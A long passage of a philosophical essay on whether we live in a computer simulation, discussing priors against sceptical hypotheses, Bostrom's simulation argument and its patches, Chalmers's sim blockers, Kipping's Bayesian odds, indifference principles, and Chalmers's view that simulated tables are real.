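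The philosopher John Hawthorne defends the possibility of knowing, without evidence, something that could be false. Suppose that some body of evidence, E, would justify a scientist in accepting a theory, T, as the best explanation of it. Before making any observations, she could have imagined E and worked out that T would explain it best. She would then seem justified in believing "if E, then T" without having used any evidence, even though E doesn't entail T and the conditional could therefore be false. Now let E be all of my experience and T the theory that the ordinary world exists. To the objection that one can conceive of E without T, Hawthorne replies that empirical knowledge doesn't require us to exclude every conceivable alternative, so it is unclear why a priori knowledge should.

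This is also consistent with Hume's point that nobody can demonstrate that something exists. The scientist's reasoning makes the conditional probable but does not demonstrate it, because it does not show that denying the conditional is contradictory.

People who dislike this conclusion can't use their experience as evidence against a sceptical hypothesis that predicts that experience. An example from Schwarz's blog concerns a zebra and a mule disguised as one. Suppose that a pen has a 30% chance of holding a zebra, a 3% chance of holding a disguised mule, and otherwise holds something that doesn't look like a zebra. A visitor looks in and sees stripes. Her credence in a zebra rises from 30% to about 91%, and her credence in a disguised mule also rises, from 3% to about 9%. If she is right to dismiss the disguised mule, it is because it was improbable before she looked.

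The narrow vat hypothesis, like the mule hypothesis, predicts my experiences, so having them makes it more probable. Weatherson (2014), in *Probability and Scepticism*, concludes that anyone who rejects scepticism must either accept deeply contingent a priori knowledge or deny that people should always update their credences by conditionalisation, the standard rule for taking evidence into account. His earlier *Scepticism, Rationalism, and Externalism* (2006) sets out a related choice for anyone who thinks that induction can tell us about the future. They must accept either that we know some substantial contingent facts a priori, or that knowledge depends heavily on facts outside the thinker's view, as strong externalists hold.

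Externalists about evidence take a version of the last option. In *Reassessing the Case Against Evidential Externalism*, Fratantonio and McGlynn define externalism as the claim that two thinkers with the same beliefs, apparent experiences and apparent memories can have different evidence. If externalists are right, someone who sees a real apple may have evidence that rules out a fake. Schwarz argues that this would let us learn too much by looking. Suppose he has put a wax apple on his desk if the third and fourth decimal digits of the gravitational constant are both 9, and a real one otherwise. You know this but you don't know the digits. If you could tell by looking that the apple was real, you could work out that the digits are not both 9. A bias against sceptical scenarios seems easier to accept than this result.

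### A worked example

Suppose that coherent experience like mine is certain in an ordinary world but occurs in only one simulation scenario in ten. The likelihood ratio for simulation is then 1/10. The table shows the result for four priors.

| Prior credence in simulation | Odds before | Odds after | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻²⁵ | 1 to 10²⁵ | 1 to 10²⁶ | about 10⁻²⁶ |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 1 to 990 | about 0.1% |
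| 20% | 1 to 4 | 1 to 40 | about 2.4% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 10 | about 9% |

Schwarz gives the smallest prior in another post, *Evidentialism, conservatism, skepticism*, as a rough figure for a more specific scenario, that I will have become a brain in a vat ten years from now. Harris reports in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* that Bostrom's credence that we are simulated is roughly 20%. That figure already takes evidence into account, so it isn't strictly a prior, but it shows how much reasonable people disagree.

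In each row the evidence cuts the odds of simulation to a tenth. When the prior is small, the credence falls by about the same factor, but in the last row it falls only from 50% to about 9%. The choice of prior changes the credence by more than twenty orders of magnitude. Even a likelihood ratio of 1/1,000 would leave someone who started at 50% with a credence of about 0.1%, far higher than that of someone who started at 10⁻²⁵ and saw no evidence.

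A tiny prior is also hard to maintain if I have any doubt about it. Suppose I am 80% confident that the right prior is 10⁻²⁵ and 20% confident that it is 10%. Averaging the two, weighted by my confidence in each, gives a prior of about 2%, almost all of it from the view I think is probably wrong. Schwarz calls himself only "moderately confident" that he isn't in a simulation, which makes sense if he has some doubts about his own premises.

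Someone with a low prior should still respond to evidence. In Schwarz's example, I know that someone tossed a fair coin ten years ago and that, if it landed tails, I have since become a brain in a vat. My credence that I am in a vat should now be about 50%, however improbable I thought this was before I heard about the coin. Even rumours that I don't find very credible might raise it from 10⁻²⁵ to 10%.

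### Insight or habit

Schwarz admits that his argument begs the question against anyone who believes that we live in a simulation, and says that we shouldn't try to argue with sceptics from premises they accept. This is a fair response to someone who rejects all learning from experience, since nobody can argue with such a person. But someone who believes that we live in a simulation may accept induction completely and think that it supports this belief. Schwarz grants that such a belief need not be incoherent.

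The need to learn also justifies a low prior for the jam worlds better than it does for simulations that run by stable laws. Without a bias against the jam worlds, I couldn't predict anything. But a sim in a lawful simulation who has seen 112 black ravens should expect another black one and will usually be right, so I could give such simulations a high prior and still learn about ravens. I would lose confidence in negative conclusions, such as that there is nothing beyond the world I observe. Schwarz thinks that rationality requires trust in our methods for reaching those conclusions too. His example of angels makes this plausible, but no theory we have predicts angels, whereas cosmologists believe in galaxies too distant for anyone to observe because theories that explain what we do observe imply that they exist. How seriously to take an unobserved layer of reality therefore depends partly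 on whether anything we observe gives us reason to expect one.

The low prior for simulation might be only a habit. Creatures that trusted their senses probably left more descendants than those that didn't, and the same would be true of simulated creatures in a simulated forest. So the bias isn't evidence of its own correctness just because it comes naturally to us. Huemer argues that some judgements of probability are more than habit. We can't perceive probabilities, so we have to infer them from observations, and each inference relies on a further judgement that the observations support the conclusion. Unless this goes on forever or in a circle, some of these judgements must have a priori justification. This seems right, but it doesn't show that the judgement that simulation is improbable is one of them.

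The indifference principle doesn't settle the question either, because its results depend on how we divide the possibilities. In Huemer's example, a car travels 100 miles in between one and two hours. If all durations are equally probable, the chance that the trip took less than an hour and a half is 1/2. If all speeds between 50 and 100 miles per hour are equally probable, it is 2/3. Huemer prefers 2/3 because the speed explains the duration, not the reverse. For the vat hypothesis, he divides the possibilities first by experiences and then by the scientists' characteristics, and both divisions favour the ordinary world. He says that a sceptic who wants a different result must propose a better division. That demand is reasonable, but it doesn't amount to an insight that simulation has a probability of 10⁻²⁵.

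### Rational and mistaken

A sim with the same priors and experiences would conclude that it was not a sim. On Schwarz's view, it would be rational but wrong, like someone who has seen a thousand black ravens, expects the next one to be black, and meets a white one. He readily accepts this because he thinks any sensible theory must allow good reasoning to lead to false conclusions sometimes. He also gives some credence to being a brain in a vat.

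Knowledge differs from justification because nobody can know something false. Turri argues in *Contingent A Priori Knowledge* that a person knows something a priori if they have a priori justification for believing it and the belief is true, but not just by accident. By this standard, I might know a priori that I am not simulated, while a sim with equally good reasons only thinks it knows. We would both be justified, and neither of us could tell from the reasoning which of us knew.

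Huemer faces a further difficulty about justified belief. Many people think that someone holding a lottery ticket doesn't know it will lose, and isn't even justified in believing outright that it will. Huemer suggests that this is because the holder knows that the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion about the winning ticket. He says the vat case is different because we have no good reason to suspect that our grounds for rejecting the vat hypothesis also support something false. But if we learned that there were conscious sims who believed they were unsimulated, we would know that someone was using the same reasoning to reach a false conclusion. By Huemer's own account, we might then no longer be justified in believing outright that we weren't sims, though we could still think it very improbable that we were.

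### Being artificial is not a sceptical scenario

The case for a low prior does not apply to the question of whether someone made me. Schwarz points out that a scenario is sceptical only for the person it deceives. If an evil scientist has built a brain in a vat that has my experiences, I would be wrong about nearly everything if I were the brain, but not if I were the scientist. A robot in a real factory is like the scientist. It sees real pumps and can learn how they work, and no hidden layer of reality surrounds it.

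A bias towards trusting memory counts against some ways of being artificial. If engineers assembled me last year, my memories of childhood are false, so that hypothesis deserves a low prior for the same reason as other large deceptions. But if engineers designed an embryo from scratch and a family then raised the child, the child's memories would all be true. The same goes for a robot that remembers being switched on. Many religious people have believed that God made them on purpose without coming to doubt that ordinary objects exist.

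Huemer's point about flexible theories helps slightly more. "Somebody made me" fits almost any body and set of abilities, so it predicts little until one says who the makers were and what they wanted. He similarly objects to explaining the planets' orbits by saying that God chooses to push them along those paths. If I was born in the ordinary way, I should expect to resemble my parents. If I do resemble them, that is some evidence against deliberate design, but I have to look at them to find out.

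## The argument that we are probably simulated

A low prior for simulation matters less if we have observed something that gives us reason to expect simulations. In 2003 Bostrom argued that the findings of ordinary science give us such a reason. If civilisations like ours tend to survive and keep improving their computers, they may simulate so many people that almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

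### Three alternatives

Bostrom calls a civilisation "posthuman" once it has developed the technologies that we can already see are physically possible, above all very powerful computers. An ancestor simulation is one that such a civilisation runs of its own history, or of variations on it, in enough detail for the people in it to be conscious. He concludes that at least one of these claims is true:

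1. Almost all civilisations at our level die out before they become posthuman.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisation runs a significant number of ancestor simulations.
3. We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

If the first two are false, a significant fraction of civilisations run ancestor simulations. Each can run a huge number, so most people with our kind of experiences are simulated, and we have no evidence that we are among the exceptions.

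Bostrom does not claim that the third alternative is true. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) writes that people often tell him they accept the argument and find it obvious which alternative holds, but that they pick different ones and many are overconfident. He gives a "substantial probability" to our being in a simulation and prefers not to put a number on it.

### Counting the sims

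Let p be the fraction of civilisations that both reach technological maturity and run ancestor simulations, and let N be the average number that each of these runs. Suppose for now that every civilisation has the same number of people before it matures and that each simulation reproduces them all. Then for every unsimulated history there are on average pN simulated ones, and the fraction of people who are sims is:

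f_sim = pN / (pN + 1)

If one civilisation in 10,000 runs ancestor simulations, and each civilisation that does so runs a million, then p = 0.0001, pN = 100, and f_sim is 100/101, or about 0.99. If p is 10⁻¹⁰ and N is still a million, pN is 0.0001 and f_sim is very nearly the same. Simulated minds are in the minority only if p is less than 1/N.

This makes it hard to defend the second alternative by finding a reason not to run simulations. Harris offers a fairly good reason: sims who run their own simulations add to the load on the computer that simulates them, which can't support endless layers, and whoever controls that computer may shut them down. A civilisation that can't rule out being simulated therefore risks its own existence by creating conscious sims. Bostrom's website, *The Simulation Argument*, answers that the reason would have to persuade nearly everyone. If a tiny fraction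 of civilisations ignored the danger, or a few members of a cautious civilisation did, most people like us could still be sims. In the first case above, 99% of people are sims even though 9,999 out of 10,000 civilisations abstain.

### The flaw and the patch

The formula goes wrong if civilisations differ greatly in size. Suppose there are only two. One has 100 trillion people and dies out. The other has 100 billion people, matures, and runs ten simulations of its history. Here p is 1/2 and N is 10, so the formula gives about 83%. But there are only 1 trillion sims and more than 100 trillion unsimulated people, so the true figure is about 1%. Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011), in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, showed that with suitable numbers all three of Bostrom's alternatives could be false together, which his argument was supposed to rule out.

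They proposed two repairs. One is to assume that civilisations that never run many simulations are not astronomically bigger than those that do. The argument still works if the non-simulating civilisations are a million times bigger, because a mature civilisation could run so many simulations. If the simulating civilisations typically had 100 billion people before maturing, the others would need to average more than 100 million billion people to break the argument. A steady population of 20 billion would take about 100 million years to produce that many.

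The other repair uses what we know about our place in history. Suppose we rank everyone by how close their birth was to the making of the first one-megahertz processor, and my rank is one billion. At most one person in any history has that rank, so the total population no longer matters. In the example, if both civilisations built such a processor, two unsimulated people and ten sims have my rank, so 83% of the people with my rank are again sims.

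This repair requires that nothing else I know distinguishes me from the sims. Bostrom and Kulczycki give an example of knowledge that would. Suppose we had reason to believe that every civilisation that runs ancestor simulations starts within a year of building its first one-megahertz processor, and switches off any simulated civilisation that takes longer. We built our first such processor decades ago and have not yet run an ancestor simulation, so we would have evidence that we were not sims.

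A later draft, *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments*, reports serious errors in both repairs, discovered while trying to write them in formal logic. The corrected versions hold up, but the draft describes them as much less impressive than the originals seemed. Part of the problem is that the arguments depend heavily on phrases like "significant number" and "extremely small".

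### Which premises need evidence

The arithmetic is a priori, and so is the principle that takes us from "most people like me are sims" to "I am probably a sim", if it is true. The size of N, however, depends on empirical estimates. In the 2003 paper, Bostrom estimates that the human brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. The low figure scales up the computation needed to imitate a piece of the retina, and the high one is based on the number of synapses and how often they fire. If 100 billion people have lived for 50 years each, simulating all their brains would take roughly 10³⁴ to 10³⁷ operations. (Bostrom's own total is ten times smaller, apparently because of a multiplication error, but the difference hardly matters here.) He estimates that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform about 10⁴² operations a second. At that speed, even the higher total would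 take only about a hundred-thousandth of a second.

Nobody could work out these numbers without studying neurons and physics. They also cover brains only. Bostrom expects simulators to fill in distant or microscopic things when somebody looks at them, though some physicists doubt that there would be enough energy even for a cheap version. Bostrom accepts that his argument depends on evidence, and thinks this is what separates it from older puzzles about demons and vats. A sceptic starts from doubt and demands a reason to give it up. Bostrom starts from what we believe about the world and argues that it commits us to one of the three alternatives. (Birch, in *On the Simulation Argument and Selective Skepticism*, is among those who think the argument undermines the evidence it needs.)

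New evidence can also shift credence among the alternatives. If we learned of a danger that destroys almost every advanced civilisation, the first would become more probable and the other two less. Coming close to technological maturity with no such danger in sight would have the opposite effect.

The argument's philosophical premise is substrate independence, without which the planet-sized computer would be full of programs that feel nothing. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, doubts this premise. He thinks experience depends partly on slow electrical oscillations that spread across regions of the brain and affect when individual neurons fire, and a computer that stores numbers describing these oscillations doesn't contain them. He also doubts that surgeons could replace neurons with chips without altering behaviour, since the timing would always be off by a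 millisecond somewhere. Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, replies that brains are noisy, so a neuron could easily have fired slightly later than it did and the person would still have acted normally. A sim only has to be like some possible human, not an exact copy of an actual one. This reply seems right about behaviour, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement about consciousness.

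If conscious software is impossible, only people with biological brains could live in a simulation. Some versions of panpsychism, the view that consciousness is a basic feature of matter, may lead to the same result. Those brains would need bodies, food and a machine to supply sensations, so simulators would be much less likely to keep large numbers of them. N would then be small, and the argument would give us much less reason to think we are simulated.

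### Sim blockers

Bostrom assumes substrate independence and plentiful computing power, but includes extinction and lack of interest as possibilities in his conclusion. In the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, Chalmers finds this division rather arbitrary and uses the term "sim blockers" for everything that might keep sims from outnumbering non-sims. His argument in *Précis of Reality+* then needs only two premises. The first is that most humanlike beings will be sims unless a sim blocker prevents it. The second is that if most humanlike beings are sims, each of us is probably one. It follows that we are probably sims unless a sim blocker exists.

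A humanlike being is one with roughly our sorts of conscious experience. Besides Bostrom's two, the blockers include the possibilities that intelligent or conscious sims are impossible, that sims need too much computer power, and that simulators will avoid making conscious ones, perhaps for ethical reasons. Chalmers adds that ours may be the only civilisation. In that case, one of Bostrom's first two alternatives is true as long as we never make any sims, even though both sound like sweeping claims about what civilisations do.

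Chalmers also finds a gap in the logic of Bostrom's conclusion. Suppose I reasonably think there is a 50% chance of a sim blocker, and in fact there is none. Bostrom's first two alternatives are then false. But I am still right to be only about 50% confident that I am a sim, so the third alternative, "we are almost certainly sims", is also false if it describes how confident I should be. The premises do support high confidence that either there is a sim blocker or we are sims.

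In *Reality+*, Chalmers puts the chance that we are sims at at least 25% or so. He gives at least even odds that conscious humanlike sims are possible and, if they are, at least even odds that they outnumber everyone else. These odds are judgements about philosophy of mind and about the future, and multiplying them doesn't make them any more certain. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Simulation Scenarios Reply to Chalmers*, considers 25% a very high probability for such a claim, high enough that it should affect what people do.

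Apart from substrate independence, his main objection concerns the simulators' motives. The argument is supposed to show that our own picture of the world predicts vast numbers of sims. Defenders who can say only "who knows why they would do it?" are no longer relying on that picture. Recreation seems a poor motive, given how much suffering there is in the world, and a scientist could learn a lot from a much smaller simulation. Chalmers answers that people already simulate things for science, engineering and prediction, and that anyone who could easily simulate whole universes would learn a great deal by varying the laws. He adds that even if there is only a 10% chance that conscious sims are possible and a 10% chance that somebody makes large numbers of them, the chance of both is 1%, assuming the two are independent. An opponent can dispute either estimate, but has to be very sure of at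 least one sim blocker to make the probability negligible.

### Kipping's even odds

The astronomer David Kipping gets a number close to one half. Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, merges Bostrom's first two alternatives into one hypothesis, that nobody ever runs simulations with conscious people in them. The rival hypothesis is that somebody does. He gives each a prior of 1/2. If nobody does, we are certainly unsimulated. If somebody does and there are S simulated realities, only one reality out of S + 1 is the original. Averaging the two gives:

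P(we are unsimulated) = 1/2 + 1 / (2(S + 1))

With nine simulated realities, the chance that we are not simulated is 55%, and with a million it is just over 50%. The chance that we are simulated therefore approaches one half as the number of simulated realities grows, but never reaches it.

The result depends almost entirely on the prior. We are certain to find ourselves in a reality on both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay where Kipping put them. If he had given each of Bostrom's three alternatives a prior of one third, the probability that we are simulated would have come out near 33%. Kipping allows that 50-50 odds may be too generous to the simulation hypothesis because it is the more complex of the two. Bostrom did not assume that the first two alternatives are false. Kipping's calculation works best against people who skip them, as Elon Musk did when he put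 the odds that we are in base reality at one in billions. In Scientific American's *Do We Live in a Simulation?*, Kipping said that Musk is right if those alternatives are false, but asked, "How can you assume that?"

Kipping also works out what would happen if we began running such simulations ourselves. That would refute the hypothesis that nobody does, and because nearly all the realities that run simulations are themselves simulated, the chance that ours is the original would fall close to zero. Thomas, in *Simulation expectation*, warns against assuming that such a discovery would raise the odds that we are sims. Someone who has just created a sim knows they are not that sim, unless the sims also have the experience of creating sims. Harris adds that running a simulation successfully would be evidence against our living in one whose makers prevent this. But success would also show that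 conscious sims are possible, and on Chalmers's figures that alone would double the chance that we are sims from 25% to 50%.

### If everyone guesses

All these estimates use the indifference principle. In Bostrom's version, if I know that a fraction x of the people with experiences like mine are sims, and I have no information about whether I am one, my credence that I am a sim should be x. In Chalmers's version, if I don't know the fraction, my credence should be its expected value. For example, if there is a 25% chance that nearly everyone like me is a sim and a 75% chance that almost nobody is, my credence should be about 25%.

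Bostrom defends the principle by asking what would happen if everyone followed it. Suppose that 99% of people like me are sims. If we all guess that we are sims, 99% of us are right, compared with 1% if we all guess that we are not. He also argues that if everyone were a sim, I could deduce that I was one, so it would be strange if my credence stayed low while the fraction rose from 99% to 99.9999% and then jumped to certainty at 100%. Bostrom made a similar reply to critics in *Bostrom's Response to My Discussion of the Simulation Argument* (Schwitzgebel 2011).

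His 2003 paper includes a simpler example. Suppose that a known percentage of the population carries a certain sequence in the inactive part of their DNA, that the sequence has no noticeable effect, and that you haven't been tested for it. Your credence that you carry it should equal that percentage. This is uncontroversial, and it doesn't require the carriers to have the same experiences as everyone else.

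The guessing argument isn't decisive on its own. It shows which guessing policy does best for a whole population, but I want to know what is true of me, given my evidence. If unsimulated people have evidence that sims lack, the two groups could guess differently and everyone could be right.

There is also a question about which average to use. Thomas replaces the claim that most people are sims with the claim that the expected ratio of sims to unsimulated people is high, which is much easier to support. A 1% chance of a million sims for every unsimulated person gives an expected ratio of at least 10,000 to 1, but an expected *fraction* of only about 1% if there are otherwise no sims. To turn the expected ratio into a credence, I would have to give a possible world more weight for containing more people like me. That is a substantial assumption, and the guessing argument doesn't establish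 it. (If the universe is infinite, both the ratio and the fraction may be undefined. Bostrom would then count observers inside a sphere and see what fraction the count approaches as the sphere grows.)

Indifference is also a problem for someone who shares Schwarz's view that simulation is very improbable before any evidence. If my credence that I am a sim must equal the expected fraction of sims among people like me, I can't keep it at 10⁻²⁵ while thinking there is a real chance that most of them are sims. I have to reject either the principle or that chance. If I reject the chance, I must be almost certain of some claim about computers, brains or future civilisations, and my only basis would be a bias that was meant to protect ordinary beliefs.

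### Elga's duplicates

Adam Elga defended indifference in *Defeating Dr. Evil with Self-Locating Belief* (2004). In Chalmers's version of the story, Dr Evil is about to press a button that will destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force makes ten exact duplicates of him, with the same experiences, and tells him that it will torture any duplicate who presses the button. If indifference is right, he should think he is ten times more likely to be a duplicate than the original, so he should not press it. Many philosophers, however, think he has good reason to believe he is the original.

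Elga also gives an argument, in which experimenters toss a coin that lands heads 10% of the time. Whichever way it lands, they duplicate a sleeping man called Al, and both men wake up in identical rooms with identical memories. In a variation, only Al wakes if the coin lands heads, and only the duplicate wakes if it lands tails.

Elga thinks that whoever wakes up in the variation should still give heads a credence of 10%, because waking gives him no evidence about the coin. He should therefore consider "heads, and I am Al" one-ninth as probable as "tails, and I am the duplicate". The same ratio should hold in the first experiment, because if he learned there that one of these two possibilities was true, he would be in the same position. But in the first experiment the coin does not affect who wakes, so "heads, and I am Al" is also one-ninth as probable as "tails, and I am Al". So the two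 tails possibilities must be equally probable. The same goes for heads, so each man should have a credence of 50% that he is Al.

In the variation, Al wakes only if the coin lands heads, which has a one-in-ten chance. Someone who rejects indifference and trusts that he is Al must therefore become sure that the coin landed heads merely because he woke up feeling normal. This awkward consequence is a better reason for indifference than the intuition about Dr Evil.

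Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, objects that such principles confuse risk with uncertainty. He argues that a man who can't tell whether he is Al is unlike a gambler who knows that a coin is fair, because the man's ignorance doesn't give him any odds. Weatherson also thinks that indifference principles tend to become incoherent in paradoxical cases. But duplicates can be counted in whole numbers, so Huemer's puzzle about whether to spread credence over speeds or durations doesn't arise in the same form for them.

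### Weatherson and the sumans

Weatherson had earlier asked, in *Are You a Sim?* (2003), which properties the indifference principle applies to. It can't apply to every property, because I may know that few people like spaghetti westerns and still be sure that I do. He uses the example of a perfectly rational woman called Rat to show that it also can't apply to every property I'm unsure I have.

Weatherson challenges the indifference principle with an example. Last night Rat stubbed her toe in a rocking chair while drinking beer, watching baseball and listening to bootleg recordings of the Go-Betweens, an experience almost nobody else has had. He defines a "suman" as either a human who has had this experience or a sim who hasn't. Suppose that more than 90% of humanlike beings are sims. Almost all of those sims are sumans, so more than 85% of humanlike beings are sumans. If Rat applies indifference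 to both properties, her credence that she is both a sim and a suman must be at least 75%. But anyone who is both has not had the experience, and Rat knows that she has. Defenders of indifference therefore need to explain why the principle works for "sim" and not for "suman".

Chalmers's version of the principle does explain it, because he counts only beings whose experiences are exactly the same as one's own. Every being with exactly Rat's experiences remembers the toe, so the sumans among them are just the humans. If 90% of these beings are sims, Rat's credence is 90% that she is a sim and 10% that she is a suman, and these credences do not conflict.

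The drawback is that there may be very few such beings. In a later blog post, *Philosophy in the Newspapers*, Weatherson (2004) raises the possibility that nobody else has exactly his experiences. Chalmers returns to the larger group of humanlike beings by arguing that the expected fraction of sims must be the same in both groups. If it weren't, some detail of my experience would be a sign that I was or wasn't a sim, and he has already taken such signs into account when deciding who counts as humanlike.

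Weatherson distrusts this step most. Having no reason to think that an evening with the Go-Betweens is more likely for a human than for a sim doesn't give me a reason to think it *equally* likely for both. I do have such a reason in the case of ancestor simulations, because their makers are trying to reproduce lives like ours. But Weatherson seems right to me about simulations in general, because their makers might want anything.

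His other objection is that Rat's evidence may go beyond her experiences. If part of her evidence is the dagger she sees, or the fact that light is striking her eyes, then a sim with the same experiences doesn't share it, because a sim has no eyes. In that case she may be confident that she is human even if she knows that most humanlike beings are sims. Weatherson concludes that this confidence is rationally permissible, but doesn't claim that it is required.

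Bostrom (2005), in *The simulation argument*, replied to the points about externalism and about artificial properties like "suman". He stressed that his argument differs from the traditional brain-in-a-vat argument in a way that matters for the externalist. A few brains in vats somewhere in the universe would give me no serious reason to doubt that I have a body, but knowing that most people with my experiences were sims would be specific evidence against what I seem to see.

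Chalmers makes the same point with a zoo where nine in ten zebras are holograms. A visitor who sees a real zebra there isn't entitled to be confident that it is real. Most externalists can accept this, because they allow other evidence to defeat the evidence of someone's senses. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio has explored a more radical option, on which the visitor may still *know* that she sees a zebra, though it would be unreasonable of her to believe it. On that view, unsimulated people could still know that they aren't simulated, but this wouldn't justify a higher credence that they aren't.

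### Counting artificial minds

Chalmers points out that Bostrom's formula leaves out conscious robots in an unsimulated world. If they are included, one could argue in a similar way that a mind is probably artificial. Unless something stops civilisations from making conscious minds in large numbers, most minds are artificial, so mine probably is too.

Bostrom accepts that others can reuse the form of his argument. He gives the example of a "terraformation argument", which concludes that we almost certainly live on a planet that some advanced civilisation made habitable and seeded with life, unless such civilisations hardly ever do this. He notes that it would work only if creatures on a seeded planet couldn't directly detect what had happened to it. Similarly, the argument about artificial minds works only if those minds can't tell themselves apart from other minds.

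Most robots could tell from their bodies and memories that they are robots. Suppose that the world one day contains 1,000 conscious robots for every human, and that the robots have metal hands and remember being built in a factory. A woman with warm hands and a mother who remembers giving birth to her should not be 99.9% confident that she is a robot. To reach that figure, she would have to ignore her body, her memories and her family, and consider only that she is conscious and can reason. By the same method she could conclude that she is an ant, since ants, if they are conscious, outnumber people and robots together.

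If she ought to ignore her hands because the question was what she can learn by reasoning alone, she must also ignore the 1,000 robots, since she could only have found out about them by looking.

Only robots that have bodies of flesh and believe they were born should worry her. In an unsimulated world, makers would have to grow each body and provide either a real childhood or false memories of one, and it is hard to see why they would do this billions of times. In a simulation, the program includes the hands, the mother and the childhood, and she has the same evidence about them as a sim has. So counting gives her reason to doubt that she was born mainly because it gives her reason to doubt that her world is unsimulated.

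Even then she would need two counts, one of sims and one of artificial people. Suppose that 90% of the people with her experiences are sims, but that simulators made a third of these sims on purpose, while the rest evolved unnoticed in universes that somebody had started from simple laws. If none of the unsimulated people are artificial, she should have a credence of 90% that she is a sim and 30% that she is artificial.

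## The view that a simulation could never be ruled out

Chalmers puts the chance that we are sims at about 25%, but he is more confident that we cannot know we are not in a perfect simulation. He accepts every step of the duplicate argument. Yet he is not a sceptic about the physical world, because he thinks the tables and trees in a simulated world are real.

### Evidence that someone could simulate

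In the Nautilus excerpt, Chalmers considers what people might offer as proof that their world is not simulated. A forest is full of detail, but a computer could in principle reproduce all the light that reaches their eyes from it. Their cats and friends may seem too lively for any program, but animals are biological systems, and he thinks a program could probably reproduce what they do. Even hunger and the weight of the body reach the brain as signals. For any evidence people offer, there is a possible simulation in which they would offer the same evidence.

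Godfrey-Smith thinks that bodily experience is harder to fake than sight. In a skateboard crash, jolts, scrapes and tangled limbs affect receptors all over the body. He also gives the example of getting too close to a fire and breathing in smoke. The fact that a headset can fool the eyes is little evidence that anyone could produce these sensations in a brain in a pod. Chalmers replies that the problem disappears for a pure sim, because the program simulates the brain along with the crash. But he preferred the pod because nobody doubts that a biological brain is conscious. If he switches to the pure sim, he also has to defend the claim that software can be conscious.

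Champagne (2024), in *The Virtual isn't Real*, complains that the simulation hypothesis seems plausible largely because people can meet almost any objection by imagining more sophisticated technology. The complaint is fair. People can do this because they assume the simulation is "perfect". If a perfect simulation is one that nobody inside could distinguish from an unsimulated world by observation, then by definition no observation can rule it out. The definition leaves open whether anyone could build one.

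It also leaves open whether I can know that I'm not in a simulation, since people know many things without being able to exclude every alternative. According to Chalmers, the philosopher Christopher Peacocke argues that I can know this. In Peacocke's view, when I see a cube, my evidence is the fact that I see a cube, not just an experience that someone in a simulation could share. He also thinks philosophical reflection shows that a simulated world would contain no cubes, so he concludes that I can know I'm not in a simulation.

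Chalmers gives the same answer as in the hologram zebra case, that seeing a cube doesn't entitle someone to be confident it is real if they have good reason to think that most people with their experiences are sims. His claim about knowledge is therefore less a priori than it looks, because it relies on the argument that there may be very many sims. Someone with good reason to believe in a sim blocker could agree that perfect simulations are undetectable and still claim to know that they aren't in one.

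### Perfect and imperfect simulations

In the Nautilus excerpt, Chalmers calls a simulation perfect if it follows all the laws of physics without approximations or exceptions. An imperfect simulation can still be undetectable. In the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, he imagines a bowl of ice that melts while nobody is watching. A program could skip simulating the melting and calculate only the temperature of the water a day later. A hurricane is riskier to simplify because it leaves traces on everything around it, which somebody may analyse. But if a program took shortcuts only where nobody would ever check, the simulation's inhabitants would have no way of finding out.

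Simulations built with few computing resources tend to have visible flaws at their edges. In the film *The Thirteenth Floor*, the simulation covers only Southern California, and when the hero tries to drive to Nevada, the mountains turn into thin green lines. Schwitzgebel suggests a better design, a single city that has existed for at least a hundred years, with a false screen at its edge and false memories for anyone who returns from a trip. Chalmers doubts that it could stay so small. If he remembers a long video call from New York with Schwitzgebel in California, something had to produce Schwitzgebel's half of the conversation. Anything good enough to do that would come close to being a simulation of Schwitzgebel, who would also report conversations with other people. Chalmers thinks a simulation would probably cover either most of the Earth or very little, such as one person thinking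 about philosophy in a room for a few minutes.

Observation can count against an imperfect simulation. Suppose I start with a credence of 80% that my world is unsimulated, 10% that it is an imperfect simulation and 10% that it is a perfect one. If 90% of imperfect simulations would have shown me a glitch by now and I have never seen one, my credence in an imperfect simulation falls to about 1%, while my credence in a perfect one rises slightly, to 11%. Some physicists have proposed looking harder for glitches. If that search found none, my total credence in simulation could fall from the initial 20% to no lower than about 11%.

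### Why a simulated table is a table

The traditional argument for scepticism has two premises: that I can't know I'm not in a simulation, and that if I can't know this, I can't know anything about the external world. Chalmers explains the reason for the second premise in *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (2003) with the example that if he is a brain in a vat, it seems that he is not really in Tucson or sitting at a desk, and may not even have a body. Most replies to the sceptic dispute the first premise, but Chalmers accepts it and disputes the second, arguing that a person in a simulation may really be sitting at a desk.

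He starts from what physical words mean. Physics describes a photon by what it does, such as how it travels and how it affects electrons. Chalmers concludes that photons are whatever plays this role. In a simulation, digital entities play it, so in a simulation photons are digital entities, and they are just as real as any other photons. Chalmers generalises the argument to the whole of physics:

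1. Our physical theories are structural. They describe patterns of cause and effect, and not what the things in the patterns are ultimately like.
2. If we are in an unsimulated universe, our physical theories are true.
3. A simulation of that universe has the same structure.
4. So if we are in the simulation, our physical theories are true there too.

This resembles Putnam's suggestion that a lifelong brain in a vat speaks its own language, in which "tree" refers to parts of the program. Helton (2023), in *On being a lonely brain-in-a-vat*, illustrates the difference with a train. An externalist can say that the brain's sentence "I am on a train" is true in the brain's language, while Chalmers can say that it is true in English. If a train is anything that runs on tracks and carries passengers, and something in the simulation does this, the simulation contains a train in our sense of the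 word.

On this view, the claim that my world is a simulation is about what lies beneath physics. Chalmers divides it into two claims, that the physical world rests on computation and that someone created it. If I came to believe both, I would have to change my views on the origin and ultimate nature of matter, but I could still believe that I have hands and that ice melts in the sun. Similarly, people who learn from physicists that a solid table is mostly empty space still believe that tables exist.

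The third premise requires a simulation to be faithful, meaning that it has the structure of a physical universe, at least in the parts our beliefs are about. A simulation can lack that structure and still look the same from inside, so we could be unable to rule it out even if our beliefs about it were false. If the program skipped the melting while I was out, for example, I was wrong to believe that the ice was melting. Chalmers accepts that unfaithful simulations would make some of our beliefs false, and denies only that they would make nearly all of them false at once.

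### Simulated space

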